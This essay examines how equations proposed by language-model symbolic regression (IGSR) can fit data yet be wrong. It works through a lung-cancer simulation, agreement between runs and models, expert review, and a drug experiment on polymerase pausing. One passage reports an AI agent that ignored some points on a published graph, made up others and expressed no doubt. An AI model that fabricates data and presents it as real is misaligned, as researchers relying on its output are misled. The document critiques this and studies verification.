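### Why a false term can keep its place

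Selection by score alone, which Saveliev and colleagues call "hallucination-free", stops a language model from discarding a useful term for an invented reason or keeping a useless one because it sounds scientific. But the score is a difference between two mean squared errors, so it measures fit, and a wrong term that predicts well gets a high score.

This happened in the lung-cancer simulation, where the tumour's volume V and the drug's concentration c follow

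dV/dt = 0.1389V − 0.01453V ln V − 0.028Vc − 0.0398Vd − 0.00398Vd²

dc/dt = u − 0.5c

Here u is the drug dose and d is the radiation dose. The first two terms are the Gompertz law, under which growth slows as a tumour gets larger and stops at about 14,000 cm³. The constants in these two terms come from runs that matched the simulation almost perfectly. The paper's list of constants gives a growth rate about 200 times smaller, which can't have produced these data.

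The table shows scores from one round of the search, in which the model had not proposed V ln V. The last column shows how many of 25 complete runs ended with each term. The score for Vc comes from a nearly identical fit.

| Term | In the true equations? | Score in one round | Runs, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vc | yes | about 640 | 24 |
| Vd | yes | 197 | 25 |
| √V | no | 110 | 13 |
| ln V, or ln(V + 1) | no | 17 | 12 |
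| u | yes | 10.8 | 21 |
| c | yes | 6.6 | 25 |
| V | yes | 2.8 | 12 |
| V ln V | yes | not proposed | 12 |
| Vd² | yes | not proposed | 0 |

If six terms were allowed, the rule would drop the true term V and keep two false ones, the square root and the logarithm. The false terms score well partly because they offset each other. For a tumour of 100 cm³, the square root adds 12.0 to the predicted growth and the logarithm subtracts 5.6, so removing only one of them makes the prediction worse.

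Twelve of the 25 runs recovered almost the whole true equation. The other thirteen imitated the Gompertz law with false terms, usually these two. One run had this equation for growth without treatment before it found the right one:

dV/dt = 1.544√V − 1.708 ln(V + 1)

| Tumour volume (cm³) | True growth (cm³ per day) | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
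| 100 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 14,000 (outside the data) | about 3 | 166 |

Within the range of the data, the imitation is good for large tumours but predicts growth 19 times too fast for a remnant of 0.1 cm³. This barely raises the mean squared error, because a third of a cubic centimetre is a small error for most tumours. But it could badly mislead a doctor who wanted to know how soon a treated tumour would return.

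IGSR's average error of 0.000787 corresponds to an R² of 0.9992, although more than half of the 25 runs had the wrong growth law. The validation error was below 0.001 for the twelve runs with the right law and about 0.023 for the others, so choosing the run with the lowest error would have found the right law. But the simulation has no measurement noise. An error of 0.023 means the predicted growth is typically wrong by about 0.2 cm³ a day, and scans of real patients are much less precise than that.

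The materials-science problems in LLM-SRBench also show that one method can predict much better than another while recovering fewer of the true terms. Of the seven methods that Saveliev and colleagues compared, IGSR had the smallest median out-of-range error, but its equations contained 8 per cent of the true terms. LLM-SR's error was 130 times as large, yet its equations contained 16 per cent of them.

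### A term that the data could not show

None of the 25 runs found the Vd² term, the quadratic part of radiation's effect. The term supplies a sixth of the total effect at a dose of 2 grays, but Saveliev and colleagues attribute its absence to its small constant, which they say makes its contribution negligible.

A better explanation is that the simulated patients receive a dose d of either 0 or 2 grays each day. For both values, d² equals 2d, so the fitting program can absorb the quadratic term into the linear one. The fitted constant for Vd was 0.04776, which is exactly 0.0398 + 2 × 0.00398. In a separate example run, IGSR used Vd² alone, with a constant of 0.02388, and the fit was also perfect.

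The two versions disagree at any other dose. At 8 grays, radiation should shrink the tumour at a rate of 0.57 per day, but the linear version gives 0.38 and the quadratic one 1.53. Each of the 25 runs used a new set of 1,000 simulated patients, but the extra data didn't help because the doses were always the same.

### How much agreement between runs is worth

Agreement between runs is strong evidence that an equation is true when the runs tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each run finds the true equation with probability 0.3 and each of 35 wrong equations with probability 0.02. The probability that three independent runs all find the true equation is 0.3³, or 0.027. The probability that they all find the same wrong one is 35 × 0.02³, or about 0.0003. If the three runs agree, the odds are therefore almost 100 to 1 that their equation is the true one.

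Suppose that one wrong equation has a probability of 0.5 because it is familiar or easy to reach. Three runs will all produce it with probability 0.125, so agreement favours the wrong equation by more than 4 to 1. Repeated runs of one language model are likely to produce the same wrong equation because they share its training, its prompt and usually its data.

Several of the lung-cancer runs returned the same wrong equation. The published counts imply that eleven runs ended with the same six true terms, while eight ended with the same incorrect set of four true and two false terms. Another three shared a variant of that incorrect set. Of the 222 possible groups of three runs that agree completely, 57 (about a quarter) give the wrong growth law. A scientist who ran IGSR three times and got the same terms each time would still have good reason to doubt them.

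Disagreement between runs can be more informative, as it was in the strain task, but different formulas can also be equivalent. Four lung-cancer runs used u² instead of u, which made no difference because the drug dose was always 0 or 5. It is therefore better to compare the runs' predictions as well as their terms.

### Voting on terms and scoring whole sets

Scientists who fit equations without language models often repeat the fit on different samples of their data. *Robust learning from noisy, incomplete, high-dimensional experimental data* (2021) uses changes in the equation's form between samples to detect missing or spurious terms. The program in *EqOD* (2026) makes 50 such fits and keeps the terms that appear in more than half. *Parameter-Aware Ensemble SINDy for Interpretable Symbolic SGS Closure* (2025) also requires a term's constant to vary little between fits.

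Resampling protects well against noise, because a term that matches the random errors in one sample will often fail in the next. But it can't reveal a gap that all the samples share. In the 2021 paper's example, one possible term is always zero in an incompressible fluid, so no sample can show whether it belongs in the equation.

A majority vote can also pick the wrong term. In the 25 lung-cancer runs, a more-than-half rule would keep √V, with 13 votes, and reject both V and V ln V, with 12 each. This isn't quite a fair test of *EqOD*'s rule, which is meant for repeated fits to a fixed list of terms.

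Some researchers give agreement a smaller role. *Freeze, Then Select* (2026) uses it only as a first filter, then refits the surviving equations and checks them on separate data. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of colliding atomic nuclei, ran PySR 25 times, compared the equations by accuracy and simplicity, and used reproducibility between runs only to break ties.

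*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) compares these approaches most directly. For each problem in LLM-SRBench, a small language model made 100 independent proposals, and a program pooled their terms with some generic ones. Three repetitions for each of the 239 problems gave 717 cases. Li compared ways of choosing up to six terms from the same pools, and counted a case as solved if the normalised out-of-range error was below one millionth.

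| Method of choosing terms | Cases solved, of 717 |
|---|---|
| Score for each term, as in IGSR | 78 |
| How often each term recurs in repeated fits | 74 |
| Joint score for each set of terms | 165–169 |

Many of the pooled terms are similar, so the data can show that a set works well without showing which terms are responsible. In a related test, Li found that a score for single terms distinguished true terms from false ones no better than chance. The comparison doesn't reproduce IGSR, which usually chooses from about eleven terms at a time and uses tree search to try many combinations. Saveliev and colleagues also report that their score worked well with strongly correlated terms in controlled tests.

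Scoring whole sets doesn't remove the underlying problem either. In one biology problem, many sets fitted the training data almost equally well, but their errors outside the range of that data differed by a factor of up to about 100,000. A language model compared the equations from a basic version of Li's method with the true ones and classified only 1 to 2 per cent as equivalent.

Li found repeated proposals more useful as a source of terms than as votes. In a test with the language model DeepSeek, the method solved 5 of 90 cases with terms from a single proposal and 23 with terms pooled from several proposals. But pooling can't supply a term that no proposal contains, and missing terms accounted for 73 per cent of the failures in that test.

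### Agreement between different models

Different language models share many errors, even though they might seem more independent than repeated runs of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one collection of tests and 60 per cent on another, about twice the baseline rates or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so agreement between models may become less informative as they improve.

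A majority vote among models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern on difficult science questions, where all four models were wrong on 6 of 46, though that sample is too small for a firm estimate.

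These were multiple-choice tests, where two wrong answers can easily match by chance. Chance matches are much less likely between wrong equations, but models that learned from the same textbooks may still propose the same familiar form. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared hypotheses that 12 models wrote in response to scientific papers. Hypotheses from different models were nearly as similar to each other as those from repeated attempts by a single model.

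Some evidence suggests that language models make the same mistakes in equations too. GPT-4 and GPT-5 left the same factor out of Kuhn's equation, and the agents in UNSATZ tended to model uninformative signals. Neither study measured how often different models proposed the same wrong equation. Saveliev and colleagues ran IGSR with nine language models, but compared only the errors of the resulting equations. Comparing the equations' terms would test for shared mistakes more directly.

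When runs or models disagree, comparing their equations can also show which measurement to make next. For the lung-cancer simulation, the linear and quadratic versions of radiation's effect fit every patient equally well, but at a dose of 1 gray the linear version predicts twice the effect. Data from a few patients at that dose would show that both are wrong, since the true effect is about 8 per cent below the linear prediction and 83 per cent above the quadratic one.

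## Expert review and laboratory tests

Saveliev and colleagues also used IGSR on a real biological problem whose true equation is unknown, unlike that of the lung-cancer simulation. A biologist reviewed one of the results, and a laboratory experiment tested a prediction from another.

### From gene data to a hypothesis

The problem concerned RNA polymerase II, which often pauses as it moves along a gene. The data locate pause sites in human cells to a single letter of DNA. They include 263 features that describe the nearby DNA sequence and how the cell packages it. One feature measures how often that stretch of DNA is wound around a nucleosome, a spool made of proteins.

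IGSR first searched for an equation that distinguishes pause sites from other sites. An anonymous biologist judged the equation plausible. It linked pausing to nucleosomes and the ends of genes, as earlier studies had, and also contained some new patterns in the DNA sequence.

In the next two rounds, Saveliev and colleagues used only pause sites and searched for an equation that predicts how strong each pause is. In the last round they added data on DNA methylation, the small chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. The new equation had two terms for the methylation signal, s:

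0.0878s − 0.2199 ln(1 + s)

If s runs from 0 for no methylation to 1 for full methylation, the sum of these terms falls from 0 to −0.065, so more methylation means weaker pauses. Biologists already knew that methylation at the start of a gene can stop the cell from copying it, but the evidence about methylation further along was conflicting. The equation suggested that methylation within genes suppresses pausing.

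Seven of ten repeated runs supported this hypothesis. So did six of ten runs on a second biological replicate, and eight of ten when each run could use only 100 randomly chosen features. The published counts don't show whether the other runs found the opposite effect or left methylation out. The third result is puzzling because a random choice of 100 features from 263 includes any particular feature only 38 per cent of the time. Either several features carried information about methylation, or the researchers kept the methylation feature in every subset.

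Saveliev and colleagues are right to call the equation only an interpretable approximation. On an earlier version of the data that lacked the methylation signal, two neural networks had errors about a third lower than IGSR's. The data therefore contain patterns that IGSR's equations miss.

### The drug experiment

To test the hypothesis, the researchers treated human colon cancer cells for three days with 5-azacytidine, a leukaemia drug that reduces DNA methylation, then let them recover for two days. Control cells received only the solvent, DMSO. The researchers then mapped about 3,000 pause sites within genes for each condition.

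Pauses were more frequent and stronger in the treated cells in both biological replicates. The p-value was 4.3 × 10⁻⁵² for frequency and 3.5 × 10⁻³³ for strength. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect.

Such tiny values partly reflect the large number of sites, and they don't measure how much pausing increased. They are also too small if the calculation treated every site as independent, because all the sites in one culture share the same handling. With only two replicates, both would show an increase a quarter of the time if chance differences between cultures were equally likely to raise or lower pausing.

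The experiment supports the equation's prediction that less methylation goes with more pausing, but not the equation's form. Many other formulas, including a straight line with a negative slope, would have predicted the same direction. If a wrong equation gets the direction right half the time, a correct prediction can at most double the odds that the whole equation is right. The equation does not predict the increase in frequency, because it covers only the strength of existing pauses.

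### What else the drug does

Only about 15 per cent of the 5-azacytidine in a cell ends up in DNA, and the rest goes into RNA, according to *How Azanucleosides Affect Myeloid Cell Fate*. *A clinical-molecular update on azanucleoside-based therapy for the treatment of hematologic cancers* explains that the drug in RNA disrupts RNA processing and protein production. *5-azacytosine induces cytotoxicity via 5-methylcytosine depletion on chromatin-associated RNA in leukemia* reports that, in leukaemia cells, the drug also removes methylation from RNA, which represses transcription. Any of these effects could change how RNA polymerase II moves, even if DNA methylation had no influence on pausing.

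The two days of recovery make this explanation somewhat less likely, because cells replace much of their RNA within days. There is also evidence that the drug's effects on DNA can matter more than its effects on RNA. *The type of DNA damage response after decitabine treatment* found that the drug's toxicity in mouse stem cells depended on its presence in DNA and on the enzymes that methylate DNA, but not on an enzyme that methylates RNA. However, that study measured toxicity, not pausing.

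A related drug, decitabine, could help to settle the question because it also reduces DNA methylation, but cells don't build it into RNA. If decitabine increased pausing by the same amount, the effects on RNA could hardly be the cause. A repeat of the experiment should also check the dose of 5-azacytidine, which the IGSR paper gives as 1 millimolar. That is 400 times the dose in the mouse study and may be a misprint for 1 micromolar. If it is correct, side effects are a much greater concern.

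Other research suggests that methylation doesn't affect pausing in the same way everywhere. *CTCF as a regulator of alternative splicing* reports that in the gene CD45, a protein called CTCF attaches to unmethylated DNA and blocks the polymerase. This fits IGSR's hypothesis and provides a possible mechanism, but it also means the idea was not entirely new. In contrast, *DNA methylation directs microRNA biogenesis in mammalian cells* links methylation to slower movement of the polymerase near certain short genes, using data from the same line of colon cancer cells. *Lsh Mediated RNA Polymerase II Stalling at HoxC6 and HoxC8* found stalled polymerase at two genes in cells with normal methylation, and active copying in cells with reduced methylation. The effect in the drug experiment may therefore be an average over sites that respond differently.

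### What a plausibility review can detect

The biologist's approval is weak evidence for the first equation, because spurious equations usually look plausible too. Suppose that 20 of every 100 equations sent to a reviewer are correct, and that the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the correct ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer then approves 18 correct equations and 56 wrong ones, so only 24 per cent of the approved equations are correct, compared with 20 per cent of all those sent.

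In a field with a large literature, a reviewer can often find support for either a positive or a negative effect. A chemical mark called H3K36me3 made a pause more likely in IGSR's first equation but was associated with weaker pauses in the second. Both results can be true, since whether the polymerase pauses and how strongly it pauses are separate questions, and Saveliev and colleagues could cite earlier studies supporting both. A biologist could likewise have defended either sign for the effect of methylation.

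Good writing can also make reviewers less critical. In *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0*, Smith, Bello and colleagues (2024) warn of a "halo effect", in which readers take a language model's eloquence as a sign that its content is true.

The evidence on how often experts catch plausible errors is indirect. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The analysis found more than 100 invented citations in 53 papers. The papers' authors and several reviewers had missed all of them. The reviewers' miss rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many invented citations they caught. The finding is still discouraging, because a citation is much easier to check than an equation.

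Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat.

A direct test of expert review would mix correct equations with altered copies, for instance with one sign reversed or one term missing, and ask experts to identify the wrong ones. The results would probably depend on how the experts check the equations. An expert who only reads an equation and its explanation is less likely to notice a missing term than one who changes the inputs and sees how the predictions respond.

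### A term missing from the source paper

Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory found a missing term in this more active way. Bhave and colleagues had asked Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, to model how a ceramic releases tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel. The agent worked from a published paper.

Neutrons damage the ceramic, and the defects trap tritium. As the ceramic warms up, some of the tritium escapes from its traps. The traps also heal, which frees the tritium inside them. If C is the amount of trapped tritium, its rate of change is

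dC/dt = trapping − rC − kC

where r is the rate of escape and k is the rate of healing. The agent left out −kC.

The agent's error came at least partly from the paper itself, which Bhave and colleagues describe as ambiguous in one place and missing the term in another. Comparing GPT-4's version of Kuhn's equation with its source would have exposed the missing factor, but the same check would probably not have caught the agent's error.

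Human review and extensive testing exposed the error, which automated checks alone did not catch. Bhave and colleagues don't name the person who found it. The incomplete model kept too much tritium in the traps and did not respond properly to healing. A reviewer who knows the physics can recognise this as wrong, because tritium can't stay in a trap that healing has removed.

The error could easily have gone unnoticed in a comparison with the measured release curve. With the published constants, r is about 0.011 per second at 700 kelvin and k is about 0.00003, so the escape term is more than 300 times larger than the missing term. The missing term would matter much more if healing were faster. The researchers later calibrated the model, allowing one healing constant to be up to 1,000 times its published value. At the top of that range, with the other constants unchanged, the missing term would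 be larger than the escape term.

Calibrating eight constants reduced the model's typical error from 23 to 9 per cent. At 700 kelvin, the model now has tritium diffusing about 18 times as fast as it would with the published constants. The lower error doesn't show whether that rate is realistic, so a reviewer needs to examine the constants as well.

In a second project, an agent had to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some points and made up others, without expressing any doubt, and the researchers had to do the work by hand. An equation fitted to the invented points could still have scored very well.

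The laboratory's rules for this software require an independent human reviewer, and Bhave and colleagues do not accept an AI reviewer as a substitute. They estimate, without a controlled comparison, that the agent cut the work on a case like the tritium model from four or five days to about six hours, a speedup that also gives reviewers more to check.

### Choosing an experiment that separates two equations

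An experiment can separate two equations only where their predictions differ by more than the measurement error. Suppose the predictions differ by Δ, and a single measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging n measurements reduces the error to σ/√n. For the difference to be three times that error, the number of measurements has to be about

n = (3σ/Δ)²

The table applies this to the two equations for the pendulum, with a stopwatch error of 0.1 seconds.

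| Length (m) | Square-root law (s) | Levelling-off curve (s) | Timings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.92 | about 240 |
| 1.27 | 2.26 | 2.26 | millions |
| 2 | 2.84 | 2.68 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 1 |

The two curves cross at 1.27 metres, so even a very careful experiment at that length could not distinguish them, but one timing at 3 metres is enough to show that the fitted curve is wrong.

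Rejecting the curve's form is harder, because a fitting program can adjust the constants to the new measurement. Refitted to the original five lengths and the new one, the levelling-off curve is again within about 0.1 seconds of all six periods. The student would need repeated timings or a much longer pendulum to rule it out. Researchers planning an experiment should therefore compare the predictions each form could still make after refitting.

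The method requires at least two candidates. They can come from repeated runs, as in the lung-cancer example, or one can be a simpler formula that fits about as well as the other.

For example, an experiment could compare IGSR's two methylation terms with a straight line that matches them at zero and full methylation. It would need a smaller dose of the drug that left some methylation in place, because both predict the same total change when all of it is removed. They differ most at about 44 per cent methylation, where IGSR's terms give a value 0.013 lower. The equation's typical error for a single site is about 0.1, but an average over 3,000 independent sites would have an error of only about 0.002, so the difference could be detected. The researchers would need enough replicates to keep other differences between the cultures from hiding such a small effect.

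### A useful prediction with a wrong explanation

A laboratory test can support a prediction even when the explanation behind it is wrong. This happened in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, where Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4's hypotheses about breast cancer. The study involved no equations.

Researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest pairs of drugs that would harm a line of breast cancer cells but spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells. It proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs used for other conditions. The researchers scored each pair by how much greater its effect was than that of the better of its two drugs alone. Three pairs scored above both positive controls, which were pairs of established cancer drugs. Given the results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, three of which had positive scores.

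The highest-scoring pair in the first round was itraconazole, an antifungal drug, with atenolol, a drug for high blood pressure. GPT-4's explanation was that itraconazole would disrupt the membranes of the cancer cells. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues think this idea came from the drug's effect on fungi, where it blocks production of ergosterol, a membrane ingredient that human cells don't make. GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked about this directly, but it had not used this fact in its hypothesis.

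A researcher who believed the wrong explanation might next look for other drugs that block ergosterol, which would be pointless in human cells. Measuring membrane damage would have tested the explanation itself.

The study provides only limited evidence that GPT-4 is good at choosing drugs. It included no drug pairs chosen at random or by cancer specialists, so it can't show whether GPT-4 did better than chance or the specialists would have. GPT-4 also chose the controls. One of the two positive controls scored below zero, although doctors use that combination against breast cancer. The researchers retested three of the successful pairs, but not the highest-scoring one, and again found positive scores.

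### More hypotheses than experiments

AI has made hypotheses much easier to produce, but experiments still take time. In IGSR's benchmark tests, each search had a three-hour limit. Treating the colon cancer cells and letting them recover took five days, before any sequencing.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. About 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25 per cent had a shrinking one. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. These figures are self-reported, and a backlog can grow because of good ideas as well as bad ones. Several Google DeepMind researchers worked on the survey, and the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and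 science funders.

A laboratory with a long queue has to choose what to test. If only one plausible proposal in five or ten is true, testing them at random uses most of the experiments on false ones. Quick checks, such as verifying units or comparing repeated runs, can remove some of these first. An experiment that distinguishes between several candidates at once also saves time.

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) recommends matching the effort of checking to how easily someone can verify the output, how much the researcher knows about the subject, and how much harm an error could do. By these criteria, an equation that only suggests the next experiment needs fairly little checking, because the experiment will test it anyway, while an equation that determines a patient's dose needs much more.

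### Medicine and public policy

The amount of a drug in a patient's blood depends on clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. With regular doses, the average concentration is

concentration = dose per hour / clearance

If an equation overestimates clearance by 50%, a doctor who relies on it will give a dose that is 50% too high. One of IGSR's benchmark problems was to predict clearance for the blood thinner warfarin. Too much warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little can allow a clot to form.

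An equation that is accurate for most patients can still lead to harmful doses for others. Suppose clearance is proportional to body weight to the power 0.75, a common rule in pharmacology, and a researcher has data only from adults who weigh 60 to 80 kilograms. A straight line can match the rule to within 0.3 per cent over that range. For a child of 10 kilograms, the same line gives a clearance 54 per cent too high, and the child would be overdosed by the same proportion. A test like the one on RNA polymerase would have supported the line, because heavier patients do clear the drug faster, as the line predicts.

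In an epidemic, a wrong explanation can be as harmful as a wrong number. Suppose each infected person used to infect 2.5 others and now infects 0.8. Restrictions on social contact may be preventing 68 per cent of infections, or 68 per cent of people may have become immune. Either explanation gives 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.8 and fits the falling case numbers. If the government lifts the restrictions, 1,000 cases will shrink to about 330 after five rounds of infection if immunity was the cause, but grow to nearly 100,000 if the restrictions were. A blood survey for antibodies would help to distinguish the two explanations before the government had to decide.

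Saveliev and colleagues describe IGSR's equations as "candidate hypotheses requiring rigorous expert review and empirical verification" before any medical or policy use. They cite their drug experiment as an example of verification, but a dosing equation would need a stricter test. Its predictions would have to be accurate for every group of patients who might receive the drug, including any children.

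Medicines regulators already work on a similar principle. In 2024, the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for regulators in many countries, published M15, a draft guideline on the use of models in drug development. It asks companies to state what question a model answers, how much the decision depends on the model, and what would happen if the decision were wrong. The evidence for the model should be in proportion to that risk, so the draft doesn't require a new experiment for every equation. The draft covers evidence that companies submit to regulators, so it doesn't apply when a doctor or health ministry takes an equation straight from a research paper.
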